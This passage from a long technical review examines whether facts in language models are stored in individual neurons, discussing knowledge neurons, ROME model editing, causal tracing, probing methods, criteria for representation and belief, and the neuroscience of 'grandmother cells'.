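| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| Ordinary training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Editing knowledge neurons worked little better than making no edit, while ROME changed the answer and mostly left answers about similar entities unchanged. ROME also did more than replace one word with another. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he worked with a fellow physician, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

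ROME worked best at the last token of the name and in the middle layers, roughly where the effects measured by tracing were largest. The researchers took this agreement as confirmation that these MLPs store the facts. But they compared averages over many facts, and these can agree even if tracing can't be used to locate any particular fact.

### Tracing does not predict the best layer to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at different layers and then used ROME to edit those layers one at a time.

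Editing was not more successful where tracing found the fact, although it should be if editing works by replacing a stored fact. The correlation between tracing and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer usually edited with ROME, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

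ROME's high success rate makes these figures less surprising. It averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation within a layer for any measurement to predict. Most of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the others.

Tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing layer 6 changed those facts too. A successful edit at layer 6 can't show that layer 6 held the fact, since an edit almost anywhere else would also have succeeded. Hase and colleagues suggest that a change in one layer can override information from several others, and summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

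They also tried editing tasks that should depend more on the original location, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, but tracing still helped little. It helped most when they trained the model to give the correct answer despite noise on the name, a task that closely imitates the tracing experiment. Even then, it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing finds where information about a fact passes through the model, whereas editing finds where an experimenter can change the output. If editing located facts correctly and tracing did not, editing should succeed in some layers and fail in others, but it mostly doesn't.

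An entity neuron in layer 2 that restores answers is likewise a good place to intervene, but that alone is no reason to think that layer 2 contains the facts. Yona and colleagues describe the neurons as access points and don't claim that the layer contains the facts.

### Two neurons for grammatical number

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) object to calling any of this knowledge. They first applied the knowledge-neuron method to grammar, having BERT choose a word such as "those" or "that" to fill the blank in sentences like "Carl cures ___ horses". The method found neuron 1094 in layer 9 for "these" and "those" with every noun they tried, and neuron 2096 in layer 10 with 93% of nouns for "this" and 75% for "that".

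Setting the plural neuron to zero made "these" and "those" less likely. It also affected plural words that were not used in the search, such as "both" and "several", and made most singular words more likely. A neuron for "these" alone would not have done this, so the neuron is related to grammatical number in general.

However, the same edit made "scattered" less likely. The word isn't grammatically plural, since "scattered rioting" is correct English, but it occurs more often with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues therefore think the neuron reflects how often words occur together, not a rule of grammar. They describe MLP weights as storing "token expression patterns", which can resemble facts or rules without being either.

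The edits also rarely changed the model's choice between the right word and the wrong one. In the most successful case, accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%. The neurons shift the probabilities, but most of the decision depends on other parts of the model.

Grammar neurons and fact neurons were in the same late layers, and the method identified similarly few of each. Niu and colleagues suggest that one mechanism handles both grammar and facts. The similarity could also come from the scoring method, which measures neurons at the blank, where late neurons have the most direct effect on the next word, whatever the word is about.

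A comparison of published neuron lists supports this explanation. Of the eight neurons that recurred in *Darkness Visible*, three have the same layer and number as neurons that Niu and colleagues found for masculine pronouns in GPT-2, and a fourth matches one for singular verbs. Four matches are far too many for chance, so the two studies almost certainly found some of the same neurons, one while looking for facts and the other while looking for grammar. A neuron that helps to choose a pronoun such as "himself" is unlikely to store a fact such as the capital of France.

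### Edits that do not spread

Niu and colleagues then tested whether ROME's edits carry over to other ways of expressing the same fact. After editing the model to name Rome as the capital of Canada, they checked whether it would complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada" rather than "Italy". After changing Anaxagoras's field from philosophy to linguistics, they checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to "linguist" than to "philosopher" as a description of him.

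In GPT-2 XL, at least 96% of the edits succeeded on the original wording, but only about 25% succeeded in reverse and 52% with the related word. The last two rates were slightly higher in Llama 2, at 33% and 58%. In one example, an edited model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

Some of the tests are stricter than they look. The reversed test requires the model to link Rome with Canada and also to drop the very common association between Rome and Italy. A person who came to believe that Canada's capital is Rome might still believe that Rome is Italy's capital.

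Niu and colleagues also criticize ROME because changing "the authors are" to "the authors is" didn't affect sentences about pilots. But ROME is supposed to leave other subjects alone, so changing Curie's profession and not Millikan's counts as a success.

Meng and colleagues had already reported that edits work in only one direction, so changing both "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and its reverse takes two edits. The two groups agree on this result but interpret it differently.

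The case against knowledge rests on the finding that edits mostly change one wording and its close variants. Someone who knows that Ottawa is the capital of Canada can express this fact in many ways. If a model's weights held such a fact, changing it should change every way of expressing it. On this view, the weights must therefore hold associations between words rather than a fact.

If an edited model completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", that is good evidence that the edit changed how the model completes certain sentences without giving it a consistent belief about Canada.

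An edit's failure to spread is much weaker evidence about the model before the edit than about the edited model. If an encyclopedia has articles on both Canada and Ottawa, and someone changes the capital in the Canada article to Rome, the Ottawa article still gives Ottawa as the capital. The encyclopedia is now inconsistent because the information was in two places, but that doesn't suggest it lacked the correct information before the change.

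In the researchers' examples, the unedited model gave the correct answer in both directions and recommended a dentist for a toothache, tooth pain and "odontalgia". The failures appeared only after the edit. To show that the original model lacked knowledge, one would have to find the same inconsistencies in it before the edit. Whether knowledge requires such consistency is a question about the whole model, discussed in a later section.

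The results rule out the simple theory that a model stores each fact once, in one place, and derives every way of expressing it from there. They don't show whether the model stores several copies of a fact or many overlapping associations.

### Different neurons for different wordings

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested whether different wordings of a fact lead to the same knowledge neurons. For each fact, they divided the number of neurons that appeared for at least two wordings by the number that appeared for at least one. If three wordings lead to neurons {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, only neuron 3 appears more than once, so the score is 1/6, or about 0.17.

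They called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a threshold. In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts were inconsistent according to all three localisation methods they tried, compared with 55% in Llama 2 7B and 42% in GPT-2. Even the consistent facts had little overlap. In Llama 3, their average score was 0.16, slightly lower than in the example.

"Christoph Ahlhaus, who has the position of" and "Christoph Ahlhaus, who holds the position of" lead to different neurons, although both sentences should end with "mayor". The original knowledge-neuron search could not have revealed this difference, because it discarded neurons that appeared for only a few wordings. Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons for inconsistent facts are associated with the query rather than the fact, and that attention helps select them.

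They also erased the neurons for one wording of each fact and measured the effect on its other wordings. On a scale where 1 is complete success, erasing an inconsistent fact in Llama 3 scored 0.34 on the original wording but only 0.04 on rewordings. For consistent facts, the score on rewordings was 0.30. Erasing the neurons for every wording of an inconsistent fact raised the score on rewordings to 0.40, but also damaged unrelated answers and roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

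The low score of 0.34 on the original wording suggests that the search often misses whatever produces the answer, so differences between wordings could come partly from errors in the search. In the same study, the researchers also chose neurons whose scores were high on average and varied little between wordings, much as the search for entity neurons does. Erasing these neurons scored 0.30 on rewordings of inconsistent facts and raised perplexity by only 9%. This suggests that even inconsistent facts have some neurons in common across wordings, which a search based on one wording is likely to miss.

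### Several sets of neurons for one fact

Several of the same researchers found that erasing a few neurons can also fail because separate sets of neurons can each produce the same answer. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) identifies such sets in GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B and calls them degenerate, a term from biology for different structures that can perform the same function while also having functions of their own. For example, one set might help the model recall a fact about COVID-19 and the capital of China, while another helps it recall the same COVID-19 fact and the capital of the United States.

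The results roughly match the redundant system described earlier. The answer's probability fell by less than 20% while at least one set remained active, and by about 40% to 60% when the researchers suppressed every set. Even then, much of the probability remained, which means it comes from outside these sets.

The researchers also trained the models on new versions of the facts and recorded which neurons' weights changed most. These neurons overlapped with the degenerate neurons by about 80% in both models, compared with 3% or less for random neurons. The result is valuable because it concerns how a model learns, not just how an experimenter can change its output. But the researchers found the degenerate neurons using gradients, which measure how strongly a small change would affect the answer. Training also changes weights according to gradients, so a large overlap is partly to be expected.

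### Neurons for relations

Other researchers group neurons by relation instead of by fact or entity. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) deactivated neurons associated with one relation and measured the effect on many facts. Deactivating more of these neurons damaged more facts. Some of them also served other relations, including ones not closely related to the first. Deactivating the neurons for one relation sometimes improved answers about another.

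*Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* found that such results depend on how researchers search for neurons, including which internal signal they use to pick them, and on how facts are categorized. The researchers found no strong set of neurons for the relation between a product and its company, but ablation had a much larger effect when they narrowed the relation to cars and their makers. The model may group facts differently from the dataset. If so, a failure to find neurons for a category can mean that the category does not match the model's grouping, rather than that its neurons are widely scattered.

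Arora and colleagues provide the best recent evidence that small groups of neurons can have identifiable functions. About 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or plural verb. The team also studied two-step questions, such as finding the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons handled individual steps, such as going from the city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the answer.

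This is consistent with the evidence that facts are spread out. A group of neurons that takes any city to its state performs a step that many facts share, and the information that Dallas is in Texas could still be spread over many other weights. Though the models and tests differ, a hundred neurons together controlled the choice of verb, while removing one of the two grammar neurons in BERT rarely changed the model's choice of word.

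### Localised and distributed storage

A model could store facts without storing any of them in a single neuron. For example, three neurons could together determine whether Ann, Bea and Cal each play tennis or football. Each neuron fires for two of the names, adding a fixed amount to a total. A positive total means tennis, and a negative one means football.

| | Neuron 1 adds 3 | Neuron 2 adds −1 | Neuron 3 adds −1 | Total |
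|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | fires | | fires | 2, tennis |
| Bea | fires | fires | | 2, tennis |
| Cal | | fires | fires | −2, football |

If a researcher sets neuron 1 to zero, the totals for Ann and Bea become −1, and the model gives the wrong sport for both. Setting neuron 2 or neuron 3 to zero changes no answers. The researcher might conclude that neuron 1 stores the fact that Ann plays tennis, but the neuron responds the same way to Ann and Bea, so changing its write vector to make Ann a footballer would make Bea one too. Ann and Cal differ in which neurons fire together.

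Real models have far more neurons and facts, so an edit can often target a combination of neurons that affects mainly one entity. This may be why ROME, which edits a whole layer's weights to change its response to a pattern of activations, works much better than changing a few knowledge neurons. Its success is compatible with distributed storage, because the edit can add a new association without finding and removing the old one.

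An entity neuron could also work with either kind of storage. In the example, whatever makes neurons 1 and 3 fire together selects Ann, even though it stores no information about sport. A neuron in layer 2 might select Obama in the same way.

A ROME edit could test whether the neuron leads to the same later processing as the name. A researcher could edit a middle layer so that the model names someone else as Obama's wife, leave neuron 10,941 unchanged, and inject it at the placeholder X. If the model favours the new name, the injection produces nearly the same activations in that layer as Obama's name does. This would not show that the layer had held the original fact, since ROME can succeed in layers that didn't. If the model still favours "Michelle", the injection probably restores the answer through different processing, and its success would be weaker evidence of how the model ordinarily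 recalls who Obama's wife is.

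## Reading entities out with probes, and criteria for representation

Researchers can probe a model without changing it, whereas injection, ablation and editing involve changing the model and measuring the effect on its answers. To probe a model, they record its activations on many inputs, label the inputs with some property, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from the activations. If the probe also works on inputs outside its training set, the activations contain information about the property.

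To see whether Qwen2.5-7B separates politicians from athletes, for example, one could record the residual stream at the last token of 1,000 names, train a probe on 800 of them and test it on the other 200. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies the activations by a list of weights for each label, adds up the products and predicts the label with the highest total.

### Accuracy that comes from the probe

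A probe's high score may reflect what the probe learned in training more than anything the model computed. Suppose the stream carries only the identity of each name. A flexible probe could memorise the label "politician" for "Merkel" and then do well on new sentences about Merkel, even if the model never grouped politicians together.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising. They probed ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, for parts of speech, using 45 possible tags. They also built a control task that gives every distinct word a random tag and keeps it wherever the word occurs, so "cat" might always count as a verb. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus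 its accuracy on the control task.

A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0. The first probe can learn almost any labelling of words, so its success on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the word itself is easier to read from the first layer.

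Control tasks have problems of their own. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they hardly resemble language. A real tagger has to use context to decide whether "love" is a noun or a verb, but a control task gives the word a single tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works through prompts scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper pointed to the opposite conclusion.

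Researchers still use the idea, but they now design the control around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

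With entities, the likely shortcut is the name. Testing a probe for profession on names that never appear in training can rule this out, but the same test isn't possible for a probe for Obama himself, because every example has to refer to him somehow. The closest substitute is to train on some ways of referring to him, such as his name, and test on others, such as "the 44th president".

### Information that the model does not use

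Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses what a probe can read. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used from BERT's last-layer activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the edited activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

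| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the commonest label | Directions deleted | Word prediction afterwards | Word prediction with random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

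Unedited, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly when it could see them in its input. A probe could easily read where phrases start, but deleting this information didn't lower BERT's accuracy. When BERT had to fill in blanks instead, the deletion lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, so the information has some use in that setting.

The row on entity types is the closest to the Obama case. Deleting information about whether a word belongs to a person, a place or some other type of entity lowered BERT's score by nearly 11 points, compared with 1.4 for random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses this information. The last row gives little support for Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that grammatical relations are important for word prediction. BERT's vectors have 768 entries, so deleting 738 directions leaves almost nothing, and random deletions did nearly as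 much damage.

Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage from deletion (rank correlation of about 0.09). Six is a small sample, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a model can leave information unused even when a probe can read it. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the original experiments, got broadly the same results, and proposed methods that delete a property with less damage to other information.

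### Readable states that do not control answers

Two studies from 2026 found the same gap in newer models. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, examined the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after an open loss, such as a fall in the price of shares they hold, than after a settled one.

The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether a gain or loss was open or settled. To get a direction, they took the average activations in layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B for settled prompts and subtracted the average for open ones. In 91.1% of 756 new pairs, the settled prompt's activations lay further along this direction. They then added multiples of the direction while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. If the direction controlled risk-taking, shifting activations towards "settled" and towards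 "open" should have had opposite effects. Both raised the average wager slightly, by 7 to 15 francs, and the median change was zero at every strength.

The edits were probably large enough. Settled and open versions of the wager prompts differed by an average of 137 units along the direction, and the strongest edit added 150, which is about the same if Walsh and Barkett measured both on the same scale. A more serious limitation is that the distinction may not influence Gemma's wagers. Pairs that differed more along the direction did not differ more in their wagers (the correlation was 0.07), so steering may have had no natural effect to reproduce. The experiment also edited only one layer, at the last token.

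*Psychological Concept Neurons* found that editing the same neurons controlled a probe's reading much better than it controlled the model's output. The researchers took 60 statements from a personality questionnaire, each belonging to one of five traits, and had Llama 3 8B name the trait. They ranked neurons by how well they picked out each trait and set the top 30% to extreme values. For some traits, making this edit in layer 16 switched a probe's reading to the targeted trait in more than 80% of cases.

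Editing the top 30% of neurons across the whole model, well over 100,000 of them, switched the model's answers to the target at most about half the time, and often switched them to a trait that nobody had targeted. Editing only layer 16 had almost no effect on the answers. The difference between the effects on the probe and on the answers is understandable, because the edited neurons write directly into the stream that the probe reads, while half the model's layers lie between them and the answer.

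A single early neuron in Qwen2.5-7B therefore has unusually strong control over answers, at least at its best setting. These studies have abundant evidence of how reliably activations separate one case from another on ordinary text, but that evidence is missing for this neuron.

### Correct answers that the model never gives

Probes can also reveal facts that a model does not produce. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact as its ability to rank correct answers above plausible wrong ones. For a given question and a given way of scoring answers,

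$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer}}.$$

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score may also use its activations. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal score ranks answers better than every external one.

One of their questions asks who manufactures the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, making eight correct-incorrect pairs. Gemma 2 9B's probability of generating each answer put "Volvo" above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K was 3/8. A linear probe on the model's activations ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K was 1.

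The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, in three models with roughly 8 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The probe read the model's activations for a question together with a candidate answer. It was trained on other questions, so it could not have memorised the facts in the test.

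In every model and for every type of question, the probe ranked answers better than any external score did, with an average relative gap of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. The best external score came from asking the model whether a proposed answer was true, which worked particularly well in Llama. So some of what a model fails to say when it answers a question can be found by proposing the answer and asking the model whether it is true.

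For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was still 7.2% under a stricter count, which included only questions where no correct answer appeared in any wording and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

These last figures depend on answers that the researchers inserted by hand. An inserted answer is always a real name from a database, while some of the wrong answers sampled from the model may be malformed or invented, so a probe could pick out the inserted answer because it looks like a proper name. Inserting the correct answer to a different question of the same type, such as another bus's manufacturer, would show how often this happens. The probe's training makes the problem less likely, because its correct examples were the model's own first-choice answers.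 Those examples should have taught the probe to favour answers the model tends to give, and the inserted answers are ones it tends not to give.

Hidden knowledge can provide evidence about storage that restored answers can't. Qwen2.5-7B could already give the restored answers when it saw the name, so ordinary prompting had shown that its weights link those names to those answers. The injection only added evidence about how the model retrieves them. When a model never produces an answer, its output is no evidence that it has stored the fact. But if a probe trained on other facts still ranks that answer first, and not because of how the answer looks, the link must come from the model's weights, though the probe doesn't show which ones.

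Someone could combine the two methods. A probe might rank the correct answer first on some of the questions that Qwen2.5-7B failed even when given the entity's name. If injecting the entity's neuron brought out those answers in particular, it would elicit answers that the name did not.

### When a score for truth counts as a belief

Gekhman and colleagues' probe gives high scores to true answers, but those scores may or may not reflect anything like a belief in the model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for an internal state that marks claims as true or false. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

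**Accuracy** requires the state to be right about claims on which the model should have true beliefs, because true beliefs are supposed to explain the model's success. Accuracy isn't enough, because many other properties coincide with truth on any usable set of examples. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested a published probe that did well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated sentences, the probe's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

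**Coherence** requires consistency across rewordings and logical combinations. If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the model shouldn't be confident that it is both even and odd.

**Uniformity** requires the same reading method to work on different subjects, such as cities and numbers. There is some evidence that current models don't meet this standard, since the direction that separates true from false can differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the standard as pragmatic, because a model that fails it might still track the truth, but in a piecemeal way that would be hard to measure.

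**Use** requires the model's output to depend on the state. If a researcher changes the model's internal state to represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, the model should give worse advice about going out in the rain.

By these standards, the most striking cases of hidden knowledge are the least like beliefs. In those cases the probe's score is accurate, so the fact is evidently in the weights, but it has no visible influence on the answers the model generates. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording per question and did not check related facts, so coherence remains untested.

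The Obama neuron might indicate who a text is about, but it doesn't mark any statement about him as true or false, so it isn't a candidate for a belief. Assessing it requires criteria for when a neuron represents a property of the input.

### Three criteria for representing a property

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding takes three such criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science and describes an experiment for each. She presents them as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. They apply to a pattern of activations across many inputs, because a single activation of, say, 3 is informative only in comparison with the neuron's activations on other inputs.

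The first criterion is **information**. The activations must carry information about the property, and a successful probe shows that they do. If $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about property $Z$ before seeing the activations $h$, and $L$ is the probe's average loss on new inputs, the information $I(Z;h)$ satisfies

$$I(Z;h) \geq H(Z) - L.$$

If half of a set of prompts name Obama, the uncertainty is one bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about whether a prompt names him.

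The second criterion is **use**, which means that the model must use this information to perform its task. To test this, a researcher changes the activations so that probes for the property become less certain while probes for other properties give nearly the same readings. Performance should then get worse in a way that fits the lost information. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after a singular subject. If the edit removes grammatical number, the two should move towards 50% each. A switch to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1% would also hurt performance, but it would not be evidence that the model had used grammatical number.

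Researchers can't test every possible probe or every other property, so Harding treats this as an ideal that experiments can approximate more or less closely. The probes should be plausible stand-ins for what the later layers do, which is one reason to prefer small, linear ones.

The third criterion is **misrepresentation**, which means it must be possible for the state to be wrong. A state that carries no information about a property doesn't represent it, so it can't misrepresent it. In Harding's example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it took "waltzes" for a verb. To check, a researcher changes the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, leaves other properties unchanged, and sees whether BERT now accepts the sentence. If it does, the original state misrepresented the word. Herrmann and Levinstein consider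 this criterion redundant for beliefs, since anything that marks claims as true or false can mark one wrongly.

### Applying the criteria to the Obama neuron

**Information.** The neuron's activation is itself a probe, a single number to compare with a threshold. Yona and colleagues show that it is steady and high at Obama's name compared with generic prompts. They measured the generic prompts at the last token of fragments such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", so they compared a name mostly with words like "in". A neuron that fired at every famous name could pass this test, but it would then have been the top neuron for many entities, and the 200 entities have 197 different top neurons. The Obama neuron therefore almost certainly carries information about which name the prompt contains.

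It is less clear whether the neuron carries information about which person the text concerns. The reported results don't include its activation for Michelle Obama, other members of the family, or descriptions such as "the 44th president". If the neuron is inactive on the description and active on every Obama, it satisfies the first criterion for the name "Obama" but only partly for Barack Obama himself. Measuring this would take a few hundred sentences and no intervention.

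**Use.** With the neuron's sign reversed, the model recalls facts about Obama only a little better than it would for an unfamiliar name. This is roughly what should happen if the model has lost the information about who Obama is. But the recall score covers only the correct answer, so it can't distinguish this loss from the edit pointing the model to another president. Probability spread over many names would indicate the loss, while a confident answer of "Laura" would indicate the switch.

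The reversal probably fails Harding's other condition too, since nobody checked whether it preserves information about other properties, such as whether the text names a person or a politician. Injection shows that later layers can respond to the neuron, but the published results combine injections at its natural value with injections at much larger values. The second criterion therefore has some support but hasn't been adequately tested.

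Suppose an experimenter forces the neuron to fire while the model processes a question about Donald Trump's wife, and the model answers "Michelle". One could say that the neuron misrepresents Trump as Obama, or that it misrepresents nothing because the experimenter caused the error.

Harding's definition supports the first description. Under it, a state is incorrect if later processing, working in its usual way, treats the input as having a property that it lacks. She allows the fault to lie in whatever produced the state, and an experimenter's edit can be seen as an artificial fault of that kind. Similarly, if someone pushes the needle of a car's fuel gauge to "full" while the tank is empty, the gauge is still wrong about the fuel.

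However, the gauge is wrong about the fuel only because the needle normally follows the fuel level and drivers rely on it. Pushing the needle doesn't establish either fact. Similarly, forcing the neuron to fire produces a misrepresentation if the neuron already represents Obama on other grounds, and otherwise only a disturbance. It cannot be evidence that the neuron meets the third criterion in either case. The published injection is even less like an error, because X names nobody and so there is no fact about who X is that the neuron could misrepresent.

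Harding's test starts from a mistake the model makes without intervention. Obama's father, a Kenyan economist, was also called Barack Obama. Suppose a text about him leads the model to name Michelle as his wife, and the neuron is active at his name. A researcher could lower the neuron's activation to its value for other people's names, check that probes for nationality and profession still give the same readings, and ask the model again. If it now answers correctly from the text, the neuron's activity caused the error. Yona and colleagues report no such experiment.

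### Detectors, pointers and representations

One could object that the neuron's firing was not a mistake about the father, since the text did contain the name "Barack Obama". On this view, the neuron only detects a familiar string and triggers other processes.

Yona and colleagues' own terms partly fit this view. They describe one half of a neuron as a detector, call the neurons access points, and suggest that they "point computation toward an entity-consistent state". They reserve "entity representation" for what the neuron writes to the stream, or for the resulting pattern. The neuron's activation is a single number, which can't contain Obama's wife, birthplace and party, just as a page number in an index doesn't contain the passage it leads to. If everything the model has stored about Obama is elsewhere, it seems natural to say that the neuron triggers a representation of him without being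 one.

The reply is that something can represent an entity without containing facts about it. The word "Obama" refers to Obama but contains no facts about him. Harding's criteria don't require such facts either. A pointer meets them if it carries information about which entity is meant, if later processing uses that information to identify the entity, and if it can be wrong. A page number, for example, represents a page for a reader who looks it up, and a misprinted number sends the reader to the wrong page.

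This reply also affects what the neuron represents. Harding intends her criteria to suit several philosophical accounts, including those that emphasise the producer of a representation, such as Karen Neander's, and those that emphasise its consumer, such as Ruth Millikan's. Here the producer is whatever makes the neuron fire, and the consumer is the later layers. If the content depends on what normally makes the neuron fire, the neuron may represent only the name, in which case it was correct to fire for the father. If the content depends on what must be true for the later layers to succeed, the neuron represents the president himself and firing for the father was a mistake, because those layers go on to supply the president's birthplace and his wife's name, which are correct only if the text is about him.

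The objection is therefore a weak argument against pointers representing in general, but it raises a stronger doubt about this neuron, because the reply assumes that later layers follow the pointer when they process ordinary text. If those layers usually identify Obama from other signals, and respond to the neuron only when an experimenter raises its activation far above its usual level, then the model does not normally use this pointer.

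## Single neurons and memory recall in the brain

Neuroscientists have long argued about whether a single cell can represent a person. Yona and colleagues present their work as a test of this idea, known as the grandmother-cell hypothesis, and call their results "broadly consistent" with it. Relevant brain research includes recordings from human cells that respond to a particular celebrity and experiments that brought back a fear memory in mice by switching cells on.

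### Where the grandmother cell comes from

The neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin invented the grandmother cell in a story he told students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a Russian surgeon erases a patient's concept of "mother" by destroying the several thousand neurons that represent her. The surgeon then turns to the neurons for "grandmother." The hypothesis therefore began as an imaginary ablation experiment, in which each concept was represented by thousands of neurons rather than one.

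The extreme version of the hypothesis holds that only one neuron represents a given person. Hardly anyone defends this, because the death of that cell would erase the memory of that person, and a researcher who records from a few dozen neurons would have almost no chance of finding the right one among a billion. A milder version allows many neurons per person, as long as each responds only to that person. This is hard to prove because nobody can show a patient everything the patient knows.

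### Cells that respond to one celebrity

*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight patients with epilepsy that drugs could not control. Doctors had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began. Fine wires added to the electrodes picked up the firing of neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus.

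Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures made a cell respond, and in a later session they showed three to eight different views of the person, landmark, animal or object in each of those pictures. To count as a response, the cell's activity had to exceed its usual firing by five standard deviations and include at least two spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send.

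The later sessions yielded 993 units, of which 343 were single neurons and 650 were "multi-units", meaning signals from several neurons that the researchers could not separate. Only 132 units responded to any picture, and those responded to an average of 2.8% of the pictures they were tested on. Fifty-one units responded to a particular person or thing across different views. The best-known neuron fired for all seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone and did not respond significantly to the other 80.

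Some cells also responded to names. A neuron in another patient fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, for a drawing of her, and for the letters "Halle Berry". Eight of the 132 responsive units responded selectively to both an individual and that person's written name. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes later recordings in which a neuron fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and more weakly for Whoopi Goldberg. A photograph and a written name have even less in common than "Paris" in two scripts, so these few cells are better evidence that a neuron can respond to a person than the spelling tests are that entity neurons respond to an entity.

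In one patient, a multi-unit responded to pictures of the Sydney Opera House and of the Baha'i Temple, and the patient identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House. The buildings look somewhat alike, but resemblance can't explain why the unit also responded to the words "Sydney Opera" and not to "Eiffel Tower". The unit seems to have fired according to what the patient thought the picture showed. Harding's criterion of misrepresentation requires a natural error like this one.

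### How many cells per person, and how many people per cell

The 2005 paper warned against concluding that each cell responds to only one thing, because some units responded to two people and the sessions tested only a tiny part of what a patient could recognise. In *Sparse but not ‘Grandmother-cell’ coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008), Quian Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues again judged the grandmother-cell interpretation unlikely. They describe the coding as sparse, meaning that only a small share of the cells responds to any one thing.

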